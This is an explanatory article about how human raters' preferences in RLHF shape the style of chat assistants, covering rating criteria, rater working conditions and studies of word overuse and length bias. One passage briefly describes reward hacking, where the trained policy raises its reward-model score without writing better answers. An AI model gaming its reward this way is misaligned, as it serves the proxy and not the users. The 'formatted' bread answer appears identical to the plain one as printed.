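# How contractor ratings shape the prose of language models trained with human feedback

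## How contractor ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The developer of a chat assistant pays people, usually contractors, to compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these raters' choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text summaries. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins further back, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

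Raters judge an answer's content (its facts and advice) and its style features together. Style features are properties of wording, length, layout or tone that can change while the content stays the same. Training on raters' choices can therefore teach a model both to be more accurate and to write in whatever style the raters happened to like.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in a public notice that in this stage text is split into tokens, chunks often just a few characters long, and the model learns which token is likely to come next. A base model continues documents, so given the line "Why does bread go stale?", it may produce an answer or four more questions, as on a quiz page.

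Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and trains the base model to imitate the answers. This produces a first version of an instruct model, an assistant that responds to requests, and it already writes somewhat like its examples.

The developer then collects preference pairs. The model writes two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater who works under written rating criteria marks the better one. Suppose that the prompt is the question about bread and that the first answer, the plain one, reads:

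Bread goes stale because its starch slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes the crumb firm. Water also moves from the crumb into the crust, which turns leathery.

The other answer, the formatted one, reads:

Bread goes stale because its starch slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes the crumb firm. Water also moves from the crumb into the crust, which turns leathery.

The two invented answers give the same facts. A rater who prefers the formatted one may have a good reason, since some readers find bullets easier to scan, but the label records only the choice. Real comparisons can be just as close. To illustrate how noisy such data can be, Lambert prints a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered him, with nearly the same content in each. The label also shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the others on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

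The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score and learns to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The facts cannot explain the label in the bread pair, so the model can learn only from layout, length and tone. One pair changes very little, but if raters favour bullets and bold type in thousands of pairs, the reward model can come to give higher scores to answers with that formatting, even on questions that no rater saw.

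In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, so no person needs to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Because the score only approximates what raters want, the policy can raise it without writing answers they would like more, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities for each token move away from those of the model it started from. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, keeps the policy closer to its earlier way of writing but leaves it less room to increase the score.

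*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter process, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the starting model as a reference, which builds in the restraint that a KL penalty supplies, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### What InstructGPT's contractors did

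InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and an average writing score of 6 out of 7, so candidates nearly had to share some of the researchers' taste to be hired. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, about three quarters were under 35; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

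The contractors began by writing prompts, because GPT-3's customers seldom submitted instructions of the kind the project needed. They also wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Most prompts for the later stages came from customers who were trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues give these sizes for the training sets:

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
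|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several answers |
| Training of the policy | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The example answers were short. Half of those written for contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, about a dozen words, and half of those written for customers' prompts were 39 tokens or fewer. This is partly because many of the contractors' prompts were sets of worked examples, where the right answer could be a single word. Even so, any habit of writing at length is unlikely to have come from these answers.

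To train the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36, and they dropped ties. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. When they checked how often contractors agreed with one another, the rate was 72.6%, so in more than a quarter of cases the label depended on who was rating.

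The reward model nonetheless learned more than individual contractors' quirks. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors whose ratings they had trained on. But all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence about people outside the project. A separate set of contractors, who had not been screened and had supplied no training data, provided a better check. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did.

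The researchers then shifted the reward scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero, and trained the policy on about 256,000 scored answers, roughly eight for every customer prompt, with a KL penalty at each token. For the largest model, this training took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures measure approval of whole answers, so they don't separate the effect of better content from that of a more agreeable manner.

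### The mixture in 2026

Developers still use contractor ratings, now alongside several other signals. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that a developer agrees on detailed instructions with a vendor, then receives the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale. Anthropic's early work and other projects reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a slight preference for the formatted bread answer would count as much as a strong one.

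Ordinary users also supply feedback when an application asks them to choose between two answers or puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Developers train on those clicks in some applications and only use them to compare models in others. In mathematics, and for instructions that a program can check, a developer can build preference pairs without a rater by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one.

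Language models called AI graders do part of the judging in place of people. They compare or score answers, often against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles, which, according to an archived Anthropic notice, guide training and serve "to make judgments about outputs". A grader that has itself gone through preference training may carry earlier raters' tastes into its scores, so human raters' influence does not necessarily shrink when they rate a smaller share of answers directly.

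Developers publish very little about how much each source of training data or feedback contributes. Anthropic lists prepared examples, ratings from people and Constitutional AI among its methods, but doesn't indicate how much each contributes. It names quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy as criteria for human reviewers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act for a model released that September, covers commissioned human data in two sentences, which mention vendors and "experienced professionals" who create examples of knowledge work. It also lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but gives no figures for raters or ratings. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which California requires, lists human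 data among other sources but describes it only as information from "human trainers and researchers". The trade outlet PYMNTS compared the first Californian filings by OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both gave general categories and named no datasets.

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all the human preference data together with the methods of collecting it. He also describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how much contractors shaped a current commercial assistant, and the evidence has to come from older systems, experiments on open models, and the text that assistants produce.

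### How a style gets into a model

An assistant that answers the bread question with a heading and bullets may have learned the habit from its pretraining text. The web has many recipe pages and FAQs laid out this way, and a base model learns to continue them. Ouyang and colleagues print an example of such inherited formatting. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, much as if it were continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences.

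The habit may instead come from the example answers. If the people who wrote them liked headings, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to use headings, whether or not any rater would have preferred them. When another model wrote the examples, the model being trained learns that model's layout and the phrases it often uses, as well as its facts.

A habit can also develop because it earns reward. If the policy sometimes writes bullets and the reward model scores those answers higher, training makes bullets more common. InstructGPT's hedging may be an example. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it first said the outcome was impossible to predict accurately, then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density, and only then said the pumpkin would break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had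 told raters to reward epistemic humility, so the raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting ratings under different instructions. They called for more study of how instructions affect the data and the finished model.

These sources of style overlap. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the policy already produces at least occasionally, so a rewarded habit will often have begun in the pretraining text or the examples. The central question about contractor ratings is how differently the assistant would write if the developer had changed the ratings and kept everything else the same.

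Comparing a model's style before and after preference training can easily mislead, as InstructGPT shows. The researchers chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the contractors' rankings had already influenced the "before" model. Reinforcement learning started from a separate version, trained with two passes over the example answers instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in. The standard InstructGPT models also received more pretraining text during reinforcement learning. A difference in style between the published SFT model and InstructGPT could therefore come from any of these choices as well as from the reward.

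## What the rating criteria ask for

A developer who wants different ratings can start by changing the written criteria. Developers seldom publish their criteria, but a few sets are available. OpenAI published excerpts in research papers in 2020 and 2022, Nathan Lambert wrote a short set in 2023, Nvidia published one in 2024, and one of Apple's leaked in 2025. They differ widely in how much guidance they give on prose.

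### Five sets of instructions

For a 2020 project that trained a model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, OpenAI gave raters six questions to ask about each summary. In order, they were whether it captured the essence of the post, expressed ideas clearly, matched the post's facts, served the same purpose, was short, and kept the post's style. A casual post, for example, called for a casual summary. OpenAI told raters that the earlier questions generally counted for more, which gave style the least weight.

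OpenAI adjusted its scoring instructions for summaries of news articles, asking raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran. The human-written summaries in that test had begun as bullet points, and OpenAI did not want raters to mark them down for that. This is an early case of a developer using the criteria to keep a style feature out of the scores.

Two years later, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to judge whether answers to all kinds of requests were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included style: answers were supposed to use clear language, not ramble and not repeat information from the question. The published excerpt of the instructions has no guidance on headings, lists or bold type. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so they could consider style as well as content. Raters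 also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and filled in 11 yes-or-no fields, which covered matters such as made-up facts and violent content but not length or layout.

OpenAI wrote that excerpt for the final evaluations, in which it told raters to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. When raters labelled the training data earlier, it told them to put helpfulness first, and it kept revising the instructions during the project. Raters may therefore have followed different wording from the published excerpt when they labelled the reward model's training data.

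Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) drew partly on OpenAI's text but kept little of it. Raters read a prompt and two answers, then set a slider between 1 (the first is much better) and 8 (the second is much better). They were to choose the more helpful answer, which Lambert defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He warned them about answers that broke off mid-word, promised to do a task without doing it, or turned into an invented conversation between an AI and a human. He left out OpenAI's warning about long answers without replacing it. A rater who likes headings and long explanations could choose them every time and still be following the instructions.

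Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) argued in *HELPSTEER* that a single preference label doesn't record why an answer won, so a model may learn to associate helpfulness with length. They had about 200 contractors in the United States score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, without comparing it with other answers.

The verbosity score depends on what the prompt calls for. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore receive different scores. A high score isn't necessarily a criticism, because an answer can earn a 4 through either repetition or rich detail. The coherence score helps a little in telling these apart, since the guidelines treat repetition as a fault there.

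In one worked example for raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the first sample answer only copies the passage's opening sentence. Wang and colleagues gave it 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness. A single overall mark would have shown that the answer failed, but not that the sentence was clear.

Apple's criteria cover prose in the most detail. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, which summarises a leaked, 170-page internal document, raters first score each answer on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction. Under language, they check that an answer suits the user's country, including its spelling and units of measurement. Under concision, they look for anecdotes, jargon, repetition and filler, though a long answer can still earn the top grade if all of it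 is relevant. Satisfaction covers the whole answer, including its formatting, and the guidelines give clean bullet points and numbered lists as examples of good structure. The rating software does not let raters choose "Highly Satisfying" for an answer they have marked as overly verbose.

Apple's raters then compare two answers and choose "Much Better", "Better", "Slightly Better" or "Same". Truth and safety matter more than eloquence and formatting. If two answers are equally true and safe, a better format can earn a "Better", and being more concise can earn a "Slightly Better". Search Engine Land could not determine whether Apple used the document for Siri or for Apple Intelligence, its wider set of AI features, and Apple had not answered the site's enquiry when the article was published.

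| Criteria | Status | Final judgement | Ties | Length | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | Official excerpt, finished project | Nine-point comparison | Rater may express indifference | Fifth of six questions | Not in the comparison excerpt |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | Official excerpt, finished project | Ranking of several answers | Allowed | Overlong answers are less helpful | No guidance |
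| Lambert, June 2023 | Official, possibly out of date | Eight-point comparison | Not allowed | No guidance | No guidance |
| Nvidia, 2024 | Official, finished project | Five separate scores | Does not apply | Separate score, relative to the prompt | No guidance |
| Apple, January 2025 | Leaked, probably out of date | Comparison after six scores | "Same" | Separate score, with a bar on the top satisfaction rating | Part of satisfaction |

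The leaked Apple guidelines in the table are version 3.3, which raters had probably stopped using by late 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 2024, version 3.2 to November 2024 and version 3.3 to January 2025. The changes were apparently small, but Apple had revised the document twice in about four months, so it probably kept revising it after the leak.

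Some developers go further and name a tone they want removed. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors on projects for Google and Meta were told to flag "preachy" answers. Under such an instruction, an accurate, harmless answer can lose marks for lecturing the user. InstructGPT's raters had already recorded whether an answer expressed a moral judgement, but that field concerned content more than tone.

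### Two criteria and the bread pair

Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers, also advises on how to write these documents. Its *Writing great instructions* recommends a style guide covering formatting and tone, because a model picks up the stylistic preferences that people introduce through rankings and fine-tuning. Mercor gives no data for this, but the advice shows that a vendor treats contractors' taste as something its clients need to control. Its sample style guide, for a general chatbot, recommends paragraphs for readability.

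Suppose one rater judges the two answers about stale bread by that rule, and another by Apple's formatting criterion. Both answers state the same facts, so neither rater can choose on accuracy. Mercor's sample rubric gives its top formatting grade only to answers that strictly follow the rules, so the first rater picks the plain answer because it is a paragraph. Apple's criterion lists clean bullet points as an example of good structure, so the second rater can reasonably pick the bulleted answer.

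Apple's rater has some discretion here, since two sentences about starch and water hardly need a list. Mercor's sample guide was not quite meant for comparisons either, since it was written for people composing example answers. But over thousands of such pairs, careful raters following these two rules could produce largely opposite labels, and no one could tell from the labels that the instructions had caused the difference.

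### Choices open to the designer

An overall preference is quick to give, and it lets raters reward qualities that the designer forgot to list. Separate scores show more of the raters' reasoning. In Nvidia's data, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together. Wang and colleagues found that the other four scores together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The rest could be noise or the effect of qualities that nobody scored, such as layout. The same contractor gave all five scores to an answer, so a good general impression may also have raised several of them.

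Wang and colleagues also argue that the work of scoring answers separately grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows much faster. This matters most when raters judge every pair. InstructGPT's raters avoided much of that work by ranking all the answers to a prompt together.

The rule on ties directly affects how much style influences the data. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to tie answers of similar quality, and it dropped those pairs from training. Lambert told raters who saw a tie to choose 4 or 5, a slight preference for one answer. A rater who considers the bread answers equal would supply no label under OpenAI's rule, but would have to prefer one under Lambert's, with little except layout to base the choice on. If the developer then records only which answer won, that slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

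Faint preferences may still be worth collecting. In its summarisation project, OpenAI found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still made the reward model more accurate. However, accuracy here means how well the model predicts raters' choices. If raters consistently broke near-ties in favour of one layout, learning that habit would also make the model more accurate.

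Designers also decide whether raters must justify a choice in writing. OpenAI's 2020 website gave raters room to explain themselves, which helped the researchers understand an odd result. On news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. These were about 50% longer on average, so raters may simply have preferred longer text. The researchers looked at 143 comparisons, found 20 in which the opening sentences had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and read the raters' explanations. The explanations made sense, since 13 of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Length still played a part overall, because longer summaries covered more, but without the explanations the researchers would have had a harder time ruling out carelessness. But writing explanations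 takes time, and a rater can choose based on appearance and come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

If the criteria don't cover length, each rater uses their own standard. But a standard is hard to define because the right length varies widely between prompts, and a flat rule in favour of short answers would penalise necessary detail. Nvidia and Apple both ask raters to judge length by how much the prompt calls for. This is sensible, but raters have to know what a sufficient answer contains, which is hard when the subject is unfamiliar.

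Examples can also work against the written rule. Mercor's guide includes conciseness in its sample rubric, but its table of dos and don'ts contrasts "detailed, thoughtful responses" with "short, unhelpful answers". In one pair of examples, the good answer explains photosynthesis in three full, formal sentences, and the bad one is a casual line about plants making food from sunlight. The good answer is more informative, longer and more formal, so a contractor can't tell which of these qualities made it good. Elsewhere in the guide, the good and bad examples of clear language are identical, presumably by mistake.

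Whether to hire generalists or specialists depends partly on what the developer wants to know. Generalists may resemble an assistant's ordinary users more closely, and they cost less. Specialists can check the claim about starch, so they have less need to trust an answer because it looks authoritative. Their expertise can also help them judge prose. Mercor's standing advertisement for teachers, *Education & Training Expert*, includes the task of flagging accurate explanations that would still confuse a student.

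None of these choices removes personal judgement. OpenAI's researchers wrote the criteria for comparing summaries, but they agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons. Their contractors agreed with them 77% of the time on the same kind of comparison, a difference within the margin of error.

### Contractors who write the rubrics

Contractors increasingly write criteria as well as apply them. In the same advertisement, Mercor tells teachers that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". It offers $30 to $85 an hour for work that includes writing a teaching problem and the reference answer used to grade a model's attempt. Mercor doesn't say in the advertisement whether people or AI do the grading.

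Accounts from workers suggest that some of these projects are large. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of people for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads describes as a portrait of precarious work across law, science and writing. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project joined by a woman named Katya, where hundreds of people were writing prompts, the ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. A screenwriter whose essay appears in Longreads was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Her work included typing rubrics and queuing on a video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. These accounts show that the work employs many people, but not what share of any model's training depends on it.

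A contractor's taste can influence more answers through a rubric than through a single rating, because a rating labels one comparison, while an AI grader can apply the same rubric to every answer the policy writes to that prompt. Suppose a contractor's rubric for the bread question requires an answer to mention recrystallising starch and the movement of water into the crust. Both answers pass. If the contractor adds "easy to scan", the formatted answer gains a point each time the grader judges that bullets are easier to scan, so training rewards the policy for using bullets.

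The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that many advertisements from developers and their vendors ask contributors to ensure "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow", and that some seek journalists and editors. A professional editor probably has firmer ideas about natural flow than most chatbot users, and may write them into the checklist.

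### Rating against the clock

The criteria assume that a rater has time to apply them. For *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed 10 current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company that supplies raters for Google's AI products. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, described dozens of tasks a day with 10 minutes for each. Another had 30 minutes per task at first and 15 about six months later. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contains two such answers, reading them once at an ordinary speed takes about four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to check their claims and decide on the scores.

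GlobalLogic divides its workers into generalist raters, who start at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21 and include some people with highly specialised knowledge. Specialists do not always receive work in their own field. One super rater told Bansal that he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he had "no knowledge". Google's contractors could once skip prompts outside their expertise, but under a guideline of December 2024 they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Lambert had allowed his raters to do some light research or skip the task.

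Written criteria are also less effective when they change often. One GlobalLogic worker complained that new guidelines arrived too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Mercor advises clients to number each version and record which one a contractor used for each task, since a developer may otherwise train on labels that reflect old rules. The GlobalLogic worker also said that raters who disagreed had to meet and settle on an answer, and that in practice the more domineering rater "bullied" the other into changing theirs. OpenAI's researchers found that discussion raised agreement, to about 95% in the summarisation project. Raters who agree after a meeting may understand the criteria better, or one may only have given in to the other.

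Working conditions differ between projects. In 2020 OpenAI paid its raters by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished, though it kept only those who met a minimum speed. It also ran a shared chat room and office hours for difficult cases. All 19 contractors who answered the later InstructGPT survey agreed the instructions were clear, and nearly 90% thought the pay was fair. The survey was small and voluntary, and Bansal spoke mainly to people who had become disillusioned, so neither group represents raters in general.

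Time pressure and unfamiliar subjects give raters a reason to rely on what they can see quickly. They can notice length, headings and a confident tone within seconds, but may need an hour to check a claim about bladder cancer treatment, a topic one GlobalLogic worker had to handle without being an expert. Bansal didn't test whether the raters she interviewed favoured longer or neater answers. Google told her that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a hurried rating could affect Gemini's prose only indirectly, for example when Google's staff use the scores to choose between versions of the model.

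## What raters prefer when the content is the same

To separate style from content, researchers give people pairs of texts with roughly the same content but different wording, length or tone, and ask which they prefer. The match is never perfect, since changing a text's style usually changes its meaning slightly.

The most direct test for vocabulary is in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), which examines whether raters' choices could explain lexical overuse, a model's tendency to use a word more often than people do in comparable text. Juzek and Ward identified words that a model uses more after its base training, then asked people to choose between abstracts with many of those words and abstracts with few.

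### Words that an instruct model adds

To find the words, Juzek and Ward sampled 10,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chat assistants were common, and kept the 9,853 that had at least 40 words. They cut each abstract in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, continue from the first half. One was the base model and the other was the instruct model that Meta had made from it. After GPT-4o had removed stray comments from the continuations, the base model's text came to about 2.3 million words and the instruct model's to 2.2 million. These words rose most:

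| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruct model, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |

The verb "nuance" is probably "nuanced" again, which the tagging software mislabelled as a verb. The percentages are so large partly because the base model hardly used these words. A rate of 0.6 uses per million means only one or two in a text of this size. The next word on the list, "radar", rose because several sampled abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model stayed on topic.

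Even so, the list includes 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of language models. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of these more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of their abstracts.

The list does not show which stage of training added the words, because Meta trained the instruct model on example answers, tool use and safety as well as on preference pairs with DPO. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other stages lead to overuse, but that is a weak reason to rule out the example answers.

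### Thirty pairs of abstracts

If ratings added the words, people should prefer texts that contain them. To test this, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama's instruct model write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any containing one of 21 words, such as "delve" and "realm", that readers might recognise as signs of AI. This left 8,710 abstracts.

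They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000. One use of "underscore" added 2.8 points, while "of", which had risen by 2%, added almost nothing. For each topic, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps and similar lengths. In these pairs, the higher-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the lower-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

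Developers often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in that region where English is official or widely used. Their average age was 30, and about 90% were from Africa, with the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, with the left and right positions shuffled, and chose the abstract they preferred overall from each pair.

The researchers excluded 187 people, 158 of them for failing attention checks and most of the others for answering too fast. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings, about 19 each. They chose the word-rich abstract over the plainer one 52.4% of the time. By a chi-square test, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if people were equally likely to choose either abstract.

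### How firm the 52.4% is

The chi-square test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent when they were not. Someone who dislikes formal prose will tend to choose the plainer abstract all 19 times. If one abstract in a pair happens to be clearer, most of the roughly 135 people who rated that pair will tend to choose it.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimated the preference at 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2. A z-value measures how far an estimate is from a reference value in standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Here the reference value was zero, so the test only shows that people chose the word-rich abstract more often than never. The useful comparison is with 0.5, and the published figures are enough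 to make it:

- Standard error: 0.524 ÷ 33.2 ≈ 0.016
- Distance from an even split: (0.524 − 0.5) ÷ 0.016 ≈ 1.5 standard errors

Researchers usually call a result significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from an even split, and this one is 1.5. The plausible range for the true preference runs from about 49% to 55.5%, so raters may have had no preference, or one about twice as strong as the estimate. The standard error is twice what it would be if the ratings were independent, so the 4,039 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

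The preference also varied a good deal between pairs. The model's estimate of the variance between pairs is 0.006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, about three times the average preference of 2.4 points. The researchers nevertheless call this variance low.

The word "nuanced" accounts for some of this variation. When the word-rich abstract contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Judging by these averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average word-rich abstract's whole score, so these pairs had some of the widest gaps in score. If people liked the listed words in proportion to their scores, these pairs should have shown the clearest preference for the word-rich version.

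Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off. This is plausible, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the ratings. The 54.5% for the remaining pairs looks stronger than the overall figure, but confirming it would require a new experiment that excludes "nuanced" from the start.

The content of each pair also matched only approximately. Llama wrote both abstracts from the same keywords, but keywords don't specify a study's findings, so the two versions could report different results. The researchers looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern of other differences, though they accept that certain sentence structures might occur more often alongside the listed words. They did not train a model on the ratings, so the experiment measured only people's preferences. It gives modest evidence that people slightly prefer some, but not all, of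 the listed words.

### The case of "delve"

"Delve" is the best-known example of lexical overuse, and raters' reactions to it further complicate the explanation. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. The researchers then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts and found that it used 21 of the rising words significantly more than human authors did.

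To see at what stage of training a model picks up this kind of prose, they ran human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions through the Llama 2 base model and the chat model made from it. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. The base model's scores were nearly equal, at 1.62 for human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The chat model's were 1.05 for human text and 0.89 for ChatGPT's. Something in the later training made ChatGPT's prose more predictable than human prose, but the measurement can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of the rest of ChatGPT's style.

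Juzek and Ward therefore ran a rating experiment with 201 people in India. For each of 30 papers, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote one abstract with at least three of the 21 words and another with none. In half the pairs, "delve" appeared in the first sentence. Participants also compared control pairs in which neither abstract contained the words, and chose evenly between them. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained for the 30 main pairs, about 20 for each.

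Overall, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). In the "delve" pairs, people chose the abstract without the words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they chose the abstract with the words about 52% of the time, which isn't evidence of a preference in a sample this small (p = 0.651). This split was exploratory too, because the researchers chose it after noticing how often ChatGPT put "delve" in the opening sentence.

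In one pair, about blood pressure after spinal injury, the first abstract "delves into the impacts" of treatment and ends with findings that "surpass previous knowledge". The other "explores the impact" and has a plainer ending. A reader might dislike the first because of "delve" or because the boast about previous knowledge seems awkward. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that forcing a word such as "surpasses" into an abstract that has nothing to do with surpassing makes the abstract worse.

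If raters dislike "delve", their choices are unlikely to have taught ChatGPT to use it. However, the people whose ratings shaped the early ChatGPT models worked before the word became notorious. Participants in 2024 may have recognised it as a sign of AI, and this may have changed the preferences the researchers were trying to measure.

Models' vocabulary has changed too. When Juzek and Ward repeated the writing task with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Raters may have come to dislike "delve", or OpenAI may have deliberately reduced its use. The researchers could not tell which, and they warn that their method may have caused part of the change.

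### Length and confidence

People have preferences about other style features, including lists, bold type and emojis. Two 2023 studies of length and tone both found much larger effects than the one for vocabulary.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained spelling mistakes, poor grammar or false statements. Each type came in versions of about 50 and 100 words. The researchers edited answers that lacked the intended errors. One answer with major errors, to a question about dealing with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

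Wu and Aji hired 377 crowd workers in the United States to judge 5,280 comparisons, and had 20 experts judge 200 of them. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were experts in English and not necessarily in the subjects of the questions. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which every type of answer starts at 1,000 and gains points by winning comparisons:

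| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above short, correct ones, which means that the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Experts rated the short, correct answer 137 points above the long, wrong one, so it would win about 69% of the time. Experts also preferred long answers to short ones when both were correct, by 133 points.

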